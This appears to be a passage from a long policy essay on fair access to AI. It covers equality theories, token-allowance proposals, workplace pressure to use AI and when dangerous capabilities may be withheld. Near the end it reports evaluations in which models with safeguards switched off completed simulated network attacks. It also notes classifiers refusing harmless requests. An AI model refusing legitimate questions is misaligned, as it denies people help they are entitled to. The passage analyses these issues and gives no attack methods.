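This account does not imply that everyone needs the same AI model. Cass thinks inequality in a good such as education threatens civic status only if the good brings power over others or if people look down on those who have less of it. Some uses of AI bring such power. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced groups could use large numbers of agents to overwhelm public consultations. If one developer has a thousand agents submit separate comments on a planning decision, residents who write their own no longer have an equal say, however good their chatbots are. Limiting agents in consultations would protect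 the residents' status better than giving them stronger chatbots.

A floor can also fail if using it marks people as inferior. Suppose a court offers lawyers a human clerk but offers people without a lawyer only a chatbot. Even if the chatbot answers every question correctly, the arrangement implies that those people matter less. This is a reason to give a floor to all citizens, including those who don't need it.

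Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is one of the main sources for this relational view of equality. On this view, people are equals when they can live together without some oppressing or looking down on others, which does not require equal shares of everything. In practice, Anderson's view also sets a threshold, because people need enough of certain goods to take part in society as equals. By this test, a film studio wrongs nobody by having a better model for making films than a hobbyist has. But an employer who uses a better model to monitor and outmanoeuvre staff may well wrong them, even if every employee has a good model at home.

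Prioritarians set no threshold and consider only who would gain and how badly off those people are. In September 2026 the British writer James O'Malley described running out of ChatGPT use, sometimes for days, on a $20 monthly plan when the next plan cost $100 (*Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*). The $80 difference would buy a $20 plan for each of four people who have no AI. Prioritarians and sufficientarians would both normally help those four first. If the $20 plan is enough, they disagree once everybody has it. A prioritarian would still favour whoever was worst off, whereas someone who holds the negative thesis would say that justice requires nothing more. Anderson would probably ask what the people with $100 plans could do to the others.

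### Why the largest minimum share can mislead

John Rawls's difference principle allows inequality only if it benefits the worst-off. In its simplest form, it requires a society to choose the distribution in which the smallest share is largest. In *FuturICT*, van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues (2012) show how this rule can mislead when the good is positional. They compare three ways to divide a good among three people: A (15, 10, 5), B (6, 5, 4) and C (3, 3, 3).

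Under the difference principle, A is best because the worst-off person gets 5 rather than 4 or 3. That is clearly right if the shares are apples. But if they are access to financial databases, the worst-off person under A has to compete with someone who has three times as much.

The formula from the invented contest among ten rivals (a person's own share minus p times the average share of the others) shows when the choice changes. The worst-off person's payoff is:

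| Distribution | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (15, 10, 5) | 5 | 1.25 | −7.5 |
| B (6, 5, 4) | 4 | 2.35 | −1.5 |
| C (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 2.1 | 0 |

A is best for the worst-off person when p is below about 0.14, B when p is between 0.14 and 0.4, and C when p is higher. The difference principle therefore picks the right distribution in every column if it is applied to how well people's lives go, and goes wrong only if it is applied to shares. Cass similarly notes that Rawls's principle requires equality when it is applied to civic status.

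Because p varies with the use, the same tenant would do best under A when asking about a diagnosis and under C when in court. This is another reason to set different rules for different uses, such as a page limit in court and none in a clinic.

Van den Hoven and colleagues also use the example of bullets, where C again seems best if everyone has a gun. Here C has a second advantage, because it puts only 9 bullets in circulation, compared with 30 under A, so everyone is safer whatever their rank. Some AI capabilities carry a similar risk. Giving everyone a better tool for breaking into computers may leave the worst-off person less safe if attackers can get it too.

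### Proposals for a floor

The market alone can take a long time to bring a good-enough version of a technology to everyone. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) compares AI with electricity, which in 1930 reached nearly 90 percent of American urban homes but only about 10 percent of farms. Private utilities saw little profit in thinly populated areas, and connecting them took years of federal loans. Axios expects the AI gap to be even harder to close, because many people who can use AI for free don't know what to do with it.

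Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026) that falling prices alone won't close the divide in access to intelligence. Whether he is right depends partly on whether closing it means giving everyone good-enough AI or the best AI. Falling prices should eventually bring any fixed level of capability within nearly everyone's reach, but people who get each new model late may never catch up with the frontier.

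Lower prices also lead people to use more AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee a month, 75 times the price of O'Malley's $20 plan. A person on that plan may well have as good a model as an Uber engineer, but can use it far less.

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which treats access to AI agents as what Rawls called a primary good, something people want whatever their other aims are. Every citizen would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful to them, and would be able to use it in practice, even if others had better agents or more of them. Van den Hoven and colleagues made a similar case for information in 2012. They also noted Sen's objection that equal shares can be unfair when people differ in what they can do with them. The same ration of rice, for example, is worth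 less to someone who is pregnant or recovering from an illness. A guaranteed minimum of AI access may therefore have to include training and human help.

Universal basic agency is the most ambitious of these proposals and the least specific. Sharp and colleagues don't say how good the agent must be, or whether the government should run one itself or subsidise private ones. They warn that a single provider could lock in its users and weaken competition. They also expect people with few other resources to depend most on agents, so a poor agent or an interrupted service would hurt them most. A guaranteed minimum is not very secure for these people if a provider can withdraw it at will.

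In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law makes the more concrete proposal that Congress give every American a monthly allowance of tokens to spend on any certified model. The Treasury would buy access in bulk, with money from a charge on the revenue of large frontier developers or from an existing fund that pays for broadband. Frazier's example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord, insurer and largest competitor all use AI against her, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges.

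The allowance for a single dispute could be small. If Maria's model read 200,000 tokens of leases, records and law and wrote 20,000, the work would cost $2.40 at December 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.2. But an allowance of $20 a month for each of about 270 million adults would cost about $65 billion a year at full price. Bulk discounts and unused allowances would lower the bill.

Frazier's plan guarantees an amount of use more than a level of capability. Since Maria can choose any certified model, she could switch to a better one when it came out, so the quality she is guaranteed would rise as the best public models improved. But her landlord could still buy far more tokens and run many agents on the case. The rules would also have to define the allowance as either a number of tokens or a sum of money, because stronger models usually cost more per token. With a fixed sum, Maria would have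 to choose between a little work from the best model and a lot from a cheaper one.

It is unclear how much a better model would help her in court. Frazier cites a finding by Julian Nyarko of Stanford that law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75 percent of the time. This suggests that AI can already give good legal advice, but it does not show that people without lawyers can use that advice well at a hearing. Frazier also reports that having a lawyer lowers the chance of removal by 35 percentage points, but that figure is for human lawyers in immigration cases, so it is weak evidence of how many evictions a token allowance would prevent.

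Frazier rejects two alternatives from company leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested "Universal Basic Compute", in which every citizen gets a slice of a future OpenAI model each month. Frazier objects that this would give one private company too much control. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed distributing advanced AI through auctions. Frazier points out that auctions guarantee nothing to any particular person. They would also favour people with more money unless everyone received the means to bid.

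Some countries have started with students. Estonia and OpenAI announced in February 2025 that secondary school students and teachers would get ChatGPT Edu, a paid version for schools, starting with the 10th and 11th grades that September. While the contract lasts, a scheme like this can remove much of the gap between students whose parents would have paid for a subscription and those whose parents would not, although some parents will still buy more. Teachers can also show students how to use the model, which is help that a token allowance does not provide. But the scheme gives nothing to most adults, and it makes a whole age group familiar with one company's product.

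### Capabilities that a subsidy cannot buy

None of these floors would have given the small hospital access to Mythos Preview in April. A token allowance can pay for a model, but its holder must also pass vetting, which Mythos 5.2 still requires. If Congress required developers to accept every token holder for every model, it would remove the safety restriction as well as the price barrier.

If "good enough" means a fixed level of capability, it might eventually include the abilities withheld today, once developers can offer them safely or open-weight models have made them common. A standard set relative to the frontier conflicts with safety restrictions immediately if the frontier includes models under trusted access, because the public could reach that standard only by getting the capabilities that developers are withholding.

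The standard based on what people can do works best here. A hospital needs someone to find and repair the flaws in its systems, and that doesn't require a model that will write an attack. Claude Security already works roughly this way for some businesses. A public floor could include such scans, and staff to make the repairs, for hospitals that can't afford them. This floor would provide protection, an approach the bullets example also supports when wider access to a capability makes everyone less safe.

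Safety restrictions can also lower the quality of AI that everyone is officially guaranteed. With the first version of Fable 5, an older model answered harmless requests that fell inside the classifiers' safety margin. A large company may be able to get those filters loosened through vetting, but a nurse with a public token allowance who asks a legitimate question about an infection probably can't. The government would therefore have to measure her access by the answers she receives rather than by the model she is entitled to use.

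## Does wide access pressure people into using AI?

Giving everyone good-enough AI helps people who want to use it, but it can make refusing harder. An employer can't expect every applicant to use a strong model when only a few have one, but it can once everyone has access. Greely and colleagues (2008) saw a similar problem with drugs in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*. Giving every student free access to enhancers during exams would make the exams fairer, but they noted that such measures may indirectly pressure students to take the drugs.

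Limiting access might seem to be the remedy. Whether it would work depends on where the pressure comes from and who would lose access.

### Orders, job offers and competition

A software developer who prefers to write code herself could be pressured to use AI in three ways. Her manager could tell her to use it or lose her job. Another company could offer her a job on condition that she uses it. Or, without any requirement, colleagues who use AI could finish more work and get the promotions. In *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism*, Erler (2020) would call the first two direct coercion, even if the employer only hinted at the requirement, and the pressure from competition indirect coercion.

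In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed telling threats from offers by comparing what will happen to a person who refuses with what would have happened in the normal course of events. The manager's order is a threat, because the developer would normally have kept her job. The other company's proposal is an offer, because declining leaves her no worse off than if the company had never contacted her. The US military can bar pilots from combat missions if they refuse to take amphetamines. That is a threat by this test, because the pilots would normally have flown.

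Harry Frankfurt, whose defence of sufficiency came up earlier, objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. His example, according to the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), is a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a worse offer. Suppose the developer's contract ends in December, and her company will renew it only if she starts using AI. She is worse off than she expected, but the company may not owe her a renewal. Once most employers dismiss people who refuse AI, dismissal becomes part of the normal course of events, so the manager's order looks less like a threat even though it harms her just as much.

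Nozick also considered comparing a proposal with what a person is morally entitled to expect. If a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating in return for some service, the slave would be better off than usual, but the proposal is still a threat because the slave is entitled never to be beaten. By this comparison, the December terms are a threat if employees are entitled to work without AI, and ordinary bargaining if they are not. Nozick's test therefore can't establish a right to refuse, because applying it requires already knowing whether employees have that right.

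Competition involves no proposal, so the test does not apply to it. Scott Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, observes that most philosophers since Nozick have treated coercion as one agent using threats to put pressure on another's will. On that view, competition pressures the developer without coercing her.

How badly a worker fares depends more on her alternatives than on what the pressure is called. Erler calls coercion conditional if a person can reasonably be expected to choose an acceptable alternative, and unconditional if all the alternatives are very bad. A manager's order to use AI is fairly mild if ten other companies would hire her without requiring it, while a job offer with the same condition is much harsher if every employer attaches it. Conditional coercion can also become unconditional as more employers adopt a requirement, and wide access to AI makes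 that more likely.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

Some employers already require their staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt it and that Shopify made using it well "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. The paper studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff in June 2025, setting a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests per engineer. It paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use. Because the target covered the whole organisation, it was less clearly a threat than Coinbase's dismissals.

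He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. Output barely changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. In the main estimate, AI use had raised a developer's output by 46 percent by the end of the period, and company-wide changes account for the rest of the doubling. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

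The study gives better evidence about the effect of AI than about the effect of the order. Everyone got the order at the same time, so there was no comparable group without it. The order probably persuaded people to start, since most developers took up Claude Code in the following months.

Several of the results suggest that the target had costs for the staff:

- Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the added output.
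- Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was about 12 percent, which could be due to chance. People who maintained old code faced the same target with less help from the tools.
- The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The average reviewer's load doubled, and a developer who wrote everything by hand would still have had more of other people's AI-written code to check.

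The company used AI reviewers to meet much of the demand for review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues did not measure software failures or how hard the code will be to maintain.

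A count of pull requests also leaves out design work, mentoring, whether people still like their jobs, and how many developers wanted to refuse. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never used either of the two AI tools the company logged, but some may have left before these tools were common. To find out whether the order harmed anyone, researchers would have to ask these developers what they lost by refusing.

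Surveys that measure only use have the same limit. He and colleagues cite a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which more than 70 percent of developers reported using AI daily. Many of them presumably like it. To measure pressure, researchers would also have to ask developers whether they could stop without harming their careers.

### What workers may refuse and what patients may expect

Greely and colleagues thought competent adults should be free to take enhancement drugs, but employers, schools and governments should generally not require them to. They allowed exceptions for jobs in which enhancement would substantially improve safety. They also wanted to discourage indirect pressure and asked unions and professional bodies to draw up guidelines, because workers who want access to enhancement may also need protection from pressure to use it.

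*When the boss turns pusher* (Appel, 2008) proposed a law, modelled on a US bill against genetic discrimination, that would let people enhance themselves but stop employers and insurers from discriminating against those who choose not to. Such a law could deal with the order and the job condition, but it would do much less about competition, because an employer can hardly ignore how much work someone does, as it could ignore genetic information. At the company with the doubled target, the law might protect a developer from being fired for never using Claude Code, but not for finishing half as much work as everyone else.

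Erler doubts that people need special protection from competitive pressure alone. People who reject most modern technology already miss out on many jobs because those jobs require computers and email. Erler imagines someone who wants an academic career but insists on submitting everything on paper. A university might kindly accommodate this person, but it would do nothing wrong by hiring someone else. Computers speed up medical research and make flying safer, and Erler thinks such benefits outweigh the pressure on people who dislike computers.

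The comparison fits AI even better than it fits drugs. Erler opposes most direct requirements to take enhancement drugs because people have a right to bodily integrity, which lets them resist unwanted interference with their bodies. A chatbot doesn't enter anyone's body, so a person who refuses to use one can't rely on this right. But Erler also supports protecting people from enhancers with harmful side effects, including effects unrelated to health. If heavy use of AI makes people lose skills, they may have a claim to that protection.

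The case for requiring enhancement is strongest where refusing it endangers others. Greely and colleagues imagined an extremely safe drug that enabled surgeons to save more patients, and asked whether it would be wrong to require it for risky operations. Some writers have argued that surgeons should have a moral obligation to take enhancers. In *Must the surgeon take the pill?*, Goold and Maslen (2014) asked whether a tired surgeon who makes a mistake could be legally liable for not having taken a drug such as modafinil. They concluded that the law is highly unlikely to impose a duty to take one.

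A duty to use AI would be easier to defend than a duty to take a drug, because the doctor would not have to put anything into their body. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 10 tumours in every 100, but miss only 6 when a program checks the same scans. A radiologist who refuses to use the program because it is irritating would miss four more tumours in every 100. An employer that only wants more output has no comparable argument for requiring AI. As Erler puts it, a company's interest in profit does not carry the same ethical weight as preventing deaths.

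Doctors owe patients a careful diagnosis, and a particular tool is only a means to it. On a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it did worse than those who worked without it, and a doctor ordered to follow a program could also do worse. No one can have a duty to use a model they can't get, so the small hospital's engineer was not negligent for failing to run Mythos Preview in April, though that did not protect the patients.

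### When people come to depend on a model

Pressure to use AI is more serious if people can't easily go back to working without it. Nyholm distinguishes a person's basic potential for intelligence from how far that person develops it. AI is unlikely to reduce the potential, at least in the short run. But people who hand over too many demanding tasks to AI may get too little practice to develop their potential fully. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a similar worry about moral decisions, which also take practice.

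Relying on AI does not always destroy skill. The customer support outages and the experiment on education and productivity suggest that people can keep some of what they gained from AI, and that much depends on how closely they engage with the work. Neither study followed people who had relied on AI for many years.

Pressure to produce more may leave people less time to engage closely with each other's work. Developers learn from one another through code review, so when colleagues write comments on fewer pull requests, a company may lose some training as well as some checking of its code.

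Losing access to AI hurts dependent users most. In an invented example, two developers can each do 100 units of work alone and 150 with AI. One keeps practising without it, while the other gives it all her work and after two years can do only 80 units alone. If both lose access, the first developer's output falls by 50 units and the second's by 70. The second can now do less than if she had never used AI, so she has a complaint that the first does not, especially if her employer ordered her to use it.

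Sharp and colleagues warn that people with few other resources are the most exposed to this. A bank can pay for a second provider and keep staff who know the old methods, but a shopkeeper usually can't do either. When Anthropic's two newest models went offline in June, customers could still use weaker models, so they lost much less than the developers in the example. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could reduce dependence by explaining their reasoning and helping users build their own skills.

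### Would restricting access relieve the pressure?

Suppose ten developers can each finish 20 tasks a month alone or 40 with AI, and their employer expects everyone to keep up with the average. If nine use AI and one refuses, the average is 38 and she falls 18 short. If the government bans AI for all ten, the average drops to 20 and she is no longer behind. But the group now finishes 200 tasks instead of 380, and the people who needed the other 180 go without them.

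If the government instead bans AI for two of the ten, the average is 36 and those two are 16 below it. They are almost as far behind as the developer who refused, but unlike her, they can't catch up by choosing to use AI. The other eight are under nearly as much pressure to use AI as before.

Erler points out that people can't, strictly speaking, be coerced into using an enhancer they can't get. But they do fall behind, so a partial ban can reduce coercion while making the people it excludes worse off. The amount of coercion is therefore a poor measure of whether an access policy is fair.

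A ban for everyone avoids that unfairness, but it protects the freedom of people who don't want AI by limiting the freedom of those who do. Erler argues that such a ban needs a justification other than freedom, such as a danger to health. The ban would also be hard to enforce against open-weight models, since many people already have copies.

Erler considers two milder measures and doubts that either would work. Workers could agree among themselves not to use enhancers, but too many would probably want the benefits. A government could tax enhancement, but people who expect it to raise their income would treat the tax as an investment. A tax on AI would probably have to be heavy to discourage its use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and a company willing to pay that would hardly notice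 a small tax. But a large tax might leave AI mainly to the richest firms.

The limits on Mythos 5.2 are a partial ban of this kind, because vetted organisations can use it and others can't. Preventing attacks may justify these limits, but relieving pressure does not. If banks with access start repairing flaws within a day, insurers may come to expect hospitals without access to do the same.

### A right to refuse

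A right to refuse would leave AI available to everyone who wants it. Its simplest form would forbid employers from rejecting or dismissing people merely for working without AI, but employers could still judge the results. The developer who finishes 20 tasks while her colleagues finish about 40 would keep her job only if 20 were enough. If the company pays by the task, she bears the cost of refusing through lower pay. If the law requires equal pay, the company or her colleagues bear it.

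US disability law offers one way to set limits. Employers must make reasonable accommodations for people with disabilities who can still do the essential parts of the job, unless this would cause the employer undue hardship. Erler would give some of the same protections to people for whom an enhancer was medically dangerous. People who refused on philosophical or religious grounds would have no such right, though Erler hopes employers would accommodate them where they could. Few people have a medical reason to avoid a chatbot, so under this proposal most people who refuse AI would depend on their employer's goodwill.

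This seems too little for people who want to protect their skills, because their employer and its customers benefit from those skills too. A developer who stays in practice can keep working during an outage and is more likely to notice when the model is wrong. The employer could let everyone work without AI one day in ten. In the example, each developer would then finish 38 tasks instead of 40, with 36 done using AI and 2 without. That 5 percent loss may be worth accepting to have staff who can still do the work themselves.

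Other rules could limit the harm from this pressure without restricting access. Erler imagines a pill that makes people happy to work 100 hours a week, which employers then come to expect of everyone. His remedy is a legal limit on working hours, like the European Union's average of 48 a week. A similar limit would protect developers whose managers are tempted to expect more evening and weekend work because of AI tools. Erler and colleagues also advise companies to invest in people's use of AI before demanding results. They cite interviews and other qualitative research by Miller and colleagues, who found that ordering staff to use AI can undermine the order's own goal if they get no time to learn.

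A right to refuse has to give way where other people would bear the risk. Many US hospitals require staff to get flu vaccinations, and some have dismissed workers who refused, though a number exempt people with religious or philosophical objections. The small hospital could apply the same distinction to AI, letting its engineer write reports without it but requiring her to run an AI scan that finds flaws she would miss.

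## When does the risk of serious harm justify withholding a capability?

An employer can sometimes require staff to use AI because refusing would endanger other people. Danger to others is also the main reason for withholding AI from someone who wants it. Philosophers debated this reason before there were AI models to withhold, and disagreed mainly about whether more intelligent people would do more to threaten the world or to protect it.

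### Does enhancement arm the wrong people?

Julian Savulescu usually defends enhancement, but in 2008 Savulescu and Ingmar Persson published a warning about it, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five main claims, which are roughly these:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
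2. Science increasingly enables small groups, or even one person, to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
3. Even if very few people want to cause such harm, a population of billions is bound to include some of them, unless moral enhancement changes people's motives.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse still.

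The third claim can hold even if no one becomes more wicked. Suppose one person in a million would commit a mass killing if they could. The chance that at least one person with the ability is willing to use it is about 0.1 percent if 1,000 people have it, and 63 percent if a million do. An AI model could spread the ability much faster than a memory drug could, because its users may not need years of study first.

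Harris rejects the first claim. In 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people, and probably saved all of them within minutes. Vaccines have saved far more people. Harris also argues that delay does harm, since people die every day from causes that faster science might have prevented. Better thinking might also prevent disasters caused by incompetence or nature, which better motives would not. Harris concludes that cognitive enhancement is humanity's best prospect of self-defence.

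Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that Schuringa's opportunity was very rare. Most people could kill several others on an ordinary day, but few ever have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country, whereas an epidemic spreads on its own.

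Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects to Persson and Savulescu's comparison of scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and that someone facing disease or crop failure has much more to gain. Fenton adds that forgoing this progress is also risky, because climate change might threaten human survival and enhanced scientists might find a solution in time.

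Fenton also points out that moral enhancement by drugs or genes would need a lot of new science, so slowing science would delay the remedy. Gordon and Ragonese develop a similar objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever wanted to pause cognitive enhancement. They claimed that it makes things worse in one respect, and they would like some of the science it speeds up to go into moral enhancement.

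Whether protection arrives in time depends on the field. A model that finds a software flaw can often help repair it, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. Harris seems closer to the truth about software. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and deliver, so Persson and Savulescu have a stronger case about biology.

A company that hosts an AI model can try to block help with weapons and leave the model's other uses available. Neither side had this option with drugs, where the choice was between enhancing people and not enhancing them.

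### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have mostly drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which bring both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back after drawing it. One of Bostrom's examples is a method that would let anyone make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials.

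According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a technology capable of such devastation. Bostrom describes one extreme remedy, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and the authorities step in as soon as someone starts to build a weapon.

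The usual objection is that this argument allows too much control. The hypothesis doesn't identify which technologies are black balls, and almost any unfamiliar one might be. If that possibility were enough to justify restrictions, a government could restrict any new ability for as long as it liked. Bostrom acknowledges that a state that watched everybody would also be very dangerous in the wrong hands. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Harris quotes, doubted that civilisation could be made safe without sacrificing too much privacy, diversity and individualism. Harris goes further and would not trade freedom for survival, but a person who makes that choice for everyone risks the lives of people who would choose differently.

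Control can amount to domination even when it rarely interferes. Sparrow makes this argument in *Better living through chemistry* about an imaginary "God machine" that intervenes only when somebody chooses to act immorally. A classifier that blocks only dangerous requests is a much smaller version of that machine. It may never block a particular user, but whoever controls it could change what it blocks.

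These objections do not disprove the hypothesis, and they are stronger against watching everyone than against withholding one capability. If withholding it works, governments have less reason to watch everyone. But the objections mean that a restriction needs better support than the possibility of a terrible outcome.

### Three tests and an invented ban

A restriction should meet three conditions:

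- access to the capability adds to the danger, compared with what people could already do without it (this extra danger is the marginal risk);
- the restriction reduces that danger, instead of moving it to another model;
- no milder measure would do the job about as well.

Suppose a million lawful users each gain $200 a year from some capability, and ten other users want to misuse it. Access raises each misuser's chance of causing $10 billion of harm by one percentage point. The expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $1 billion. A ban averts all of this and costs the lawful users $200 million, so its net benefit is $800 million.

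If misusers could already do nearly as well with a search engine, the ban may fail the first test. If access adds only 0.1 percentage points to each misuser's chance of causing harm, the ban averts $100 million of harm but costs $200 million. It breaks even if access adds 0.2 percentage points.

If 90 percent of the danger moves to other models, the ban averts only $100 million in harm and fails the second test. It is worth having only if less than 80 percent moves.

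For the third test, suppose the developer could screen users instead, and that screening stops 90 percent of misusers but also refuses 10 percent of lawful users. It averts $900 million of harm and costs lawful users $20 million, so it beats the ban:

| Net benefit | No danger moves | 90% of the danger moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | $800 million | −$100 million |
| Screening | $880 million | $70 million |

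Screening is better than a full ban in this example because the one misuser it misses represents $100 million of expected harm, while a ban would cost lawful users another $180 million. But if each misuser could cause $20 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, the missed misuser would represent $200 million, and the ban would be slightly better. Even at $10 billion, the ban would be better if the missed misuser were the most skilled of the ten and accounted for half the danger. Screening would then have a net benefit of $480 million, compared with $800 million for the ban. So the case for a complete ban is strongest where the worst outcome is enormous and the people most able to cause it are also the best at avoiding detection.

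These calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows. A developer can't count the people who would misuse a model, and experts could easily disagree about whether access adds 1 percentage point or 0.1 to each misuser's chance of success, a tenfold difference that is enough to reverse the answer. A year without serious harm would also prove very little, because even without the ban, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the ten misusers succeeds because of the model.

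The calculations also measure every loss in money, although a user who loses some convenience and a person who dies in an epidemic do not have the same kind of claim. They don't show who bears the $20 million in losses from wrongful refusals, which may fall mostly on a few people. They include lawful users' own gains but not the protection those users give others, which was Harris and Fenton's main point. If defenders with access cut each misuser's added chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a ban would do more harm than good.

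Human extinction is the hardest harm to weigh. If a calculation treats it as infinitely bad, even a one in a trillion chance of it justifies any restriction, so the objection to Bostrom applies again. For harms that severe, it seems reasonable to restrict a capability on weaker evidence than usual, but there should still be some evidence that access to it adds to the danger.

### How much danger does access add?

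The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received instructions or a list of materials to use.

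Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on some parts of the work. Sixty-nine percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though chance could just about explain the difference. They also grew the cells about six days sooner and got further through the steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

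The trial can't rule out that AI substantially affects whether people finish the whole sequence of tasks, because so few people in either group did. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have detected this only about 36 percent of the time. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected far more people to finish, 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

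The computer-based study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger benefit. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 on its own already did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the laboratory trial's researchers, published by METR (2026).

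Laboratory work also requires manual skill and trained observation, which probably explains much of the difference. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices also struggled to tell when a model was wrong, much as the weaker Kenyan business owners did. A developer that tests a model only with written questions may therefore overestimate how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory.

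Trained biologists may be a greater concern than beginners, even if AI improves their chances by a smaller factor. If a beginner has a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI, even the top of the trial's range adds only about 0.16 percentage points, which is below the hypothetical ban's break-even point. If a trained biologist has a 5 percent chance, a factor of 1.4 adds two percentage points. This comparison is only illustrative, because the trial measured these factors in novices.

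The models have also improved since the trial ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because people will get better at using AI and developers will build tools around it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents can now do some biological design work, which opens specialised software to more people, and how they let experts test many more designs than before. The trial is fairly good evidence that a novice with a 2025 chatbot was not much more dangerous than one with a search engine, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger from an expert with agents in December 2026.

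Hacking requires no laboratory work that would slow people down. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest one without human help in every completed run, although its designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released months earlier, never solved it. The institute had switched off the models' security safeguards, so the result shows the capability those safeguards restrict rather than what an ordinary customer can do. This is strong evidence that the newest models' hacking skills meet the first test for withholding a capability.

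Real attacks have been less advanced. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. But Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting familiar kinds of weakness and their tools gave them no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This still adds to the danger, because an attacker who can try a hundred organisations for what it would cost to try one will find more that left something unprotected.

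### Does the danger move to other models?

According to the NCSC, attackers' costs fell largely because they could combine freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers. Limits on a model like Mythos 5.2 don't stop attackers from using open-weight models. Developers can do more to prevent resale, for example by checking customers' identities and watching for shared accounts.

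This is evidence that the limits no longer prevent much of the ordinary danger, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The NCSC has seen only the attacks that are still possible with the limits in place. Worse attacks might occur if everyone could use the strongest models without safeguards.

How long a restriction can work depends on how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached the current best open model's score. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

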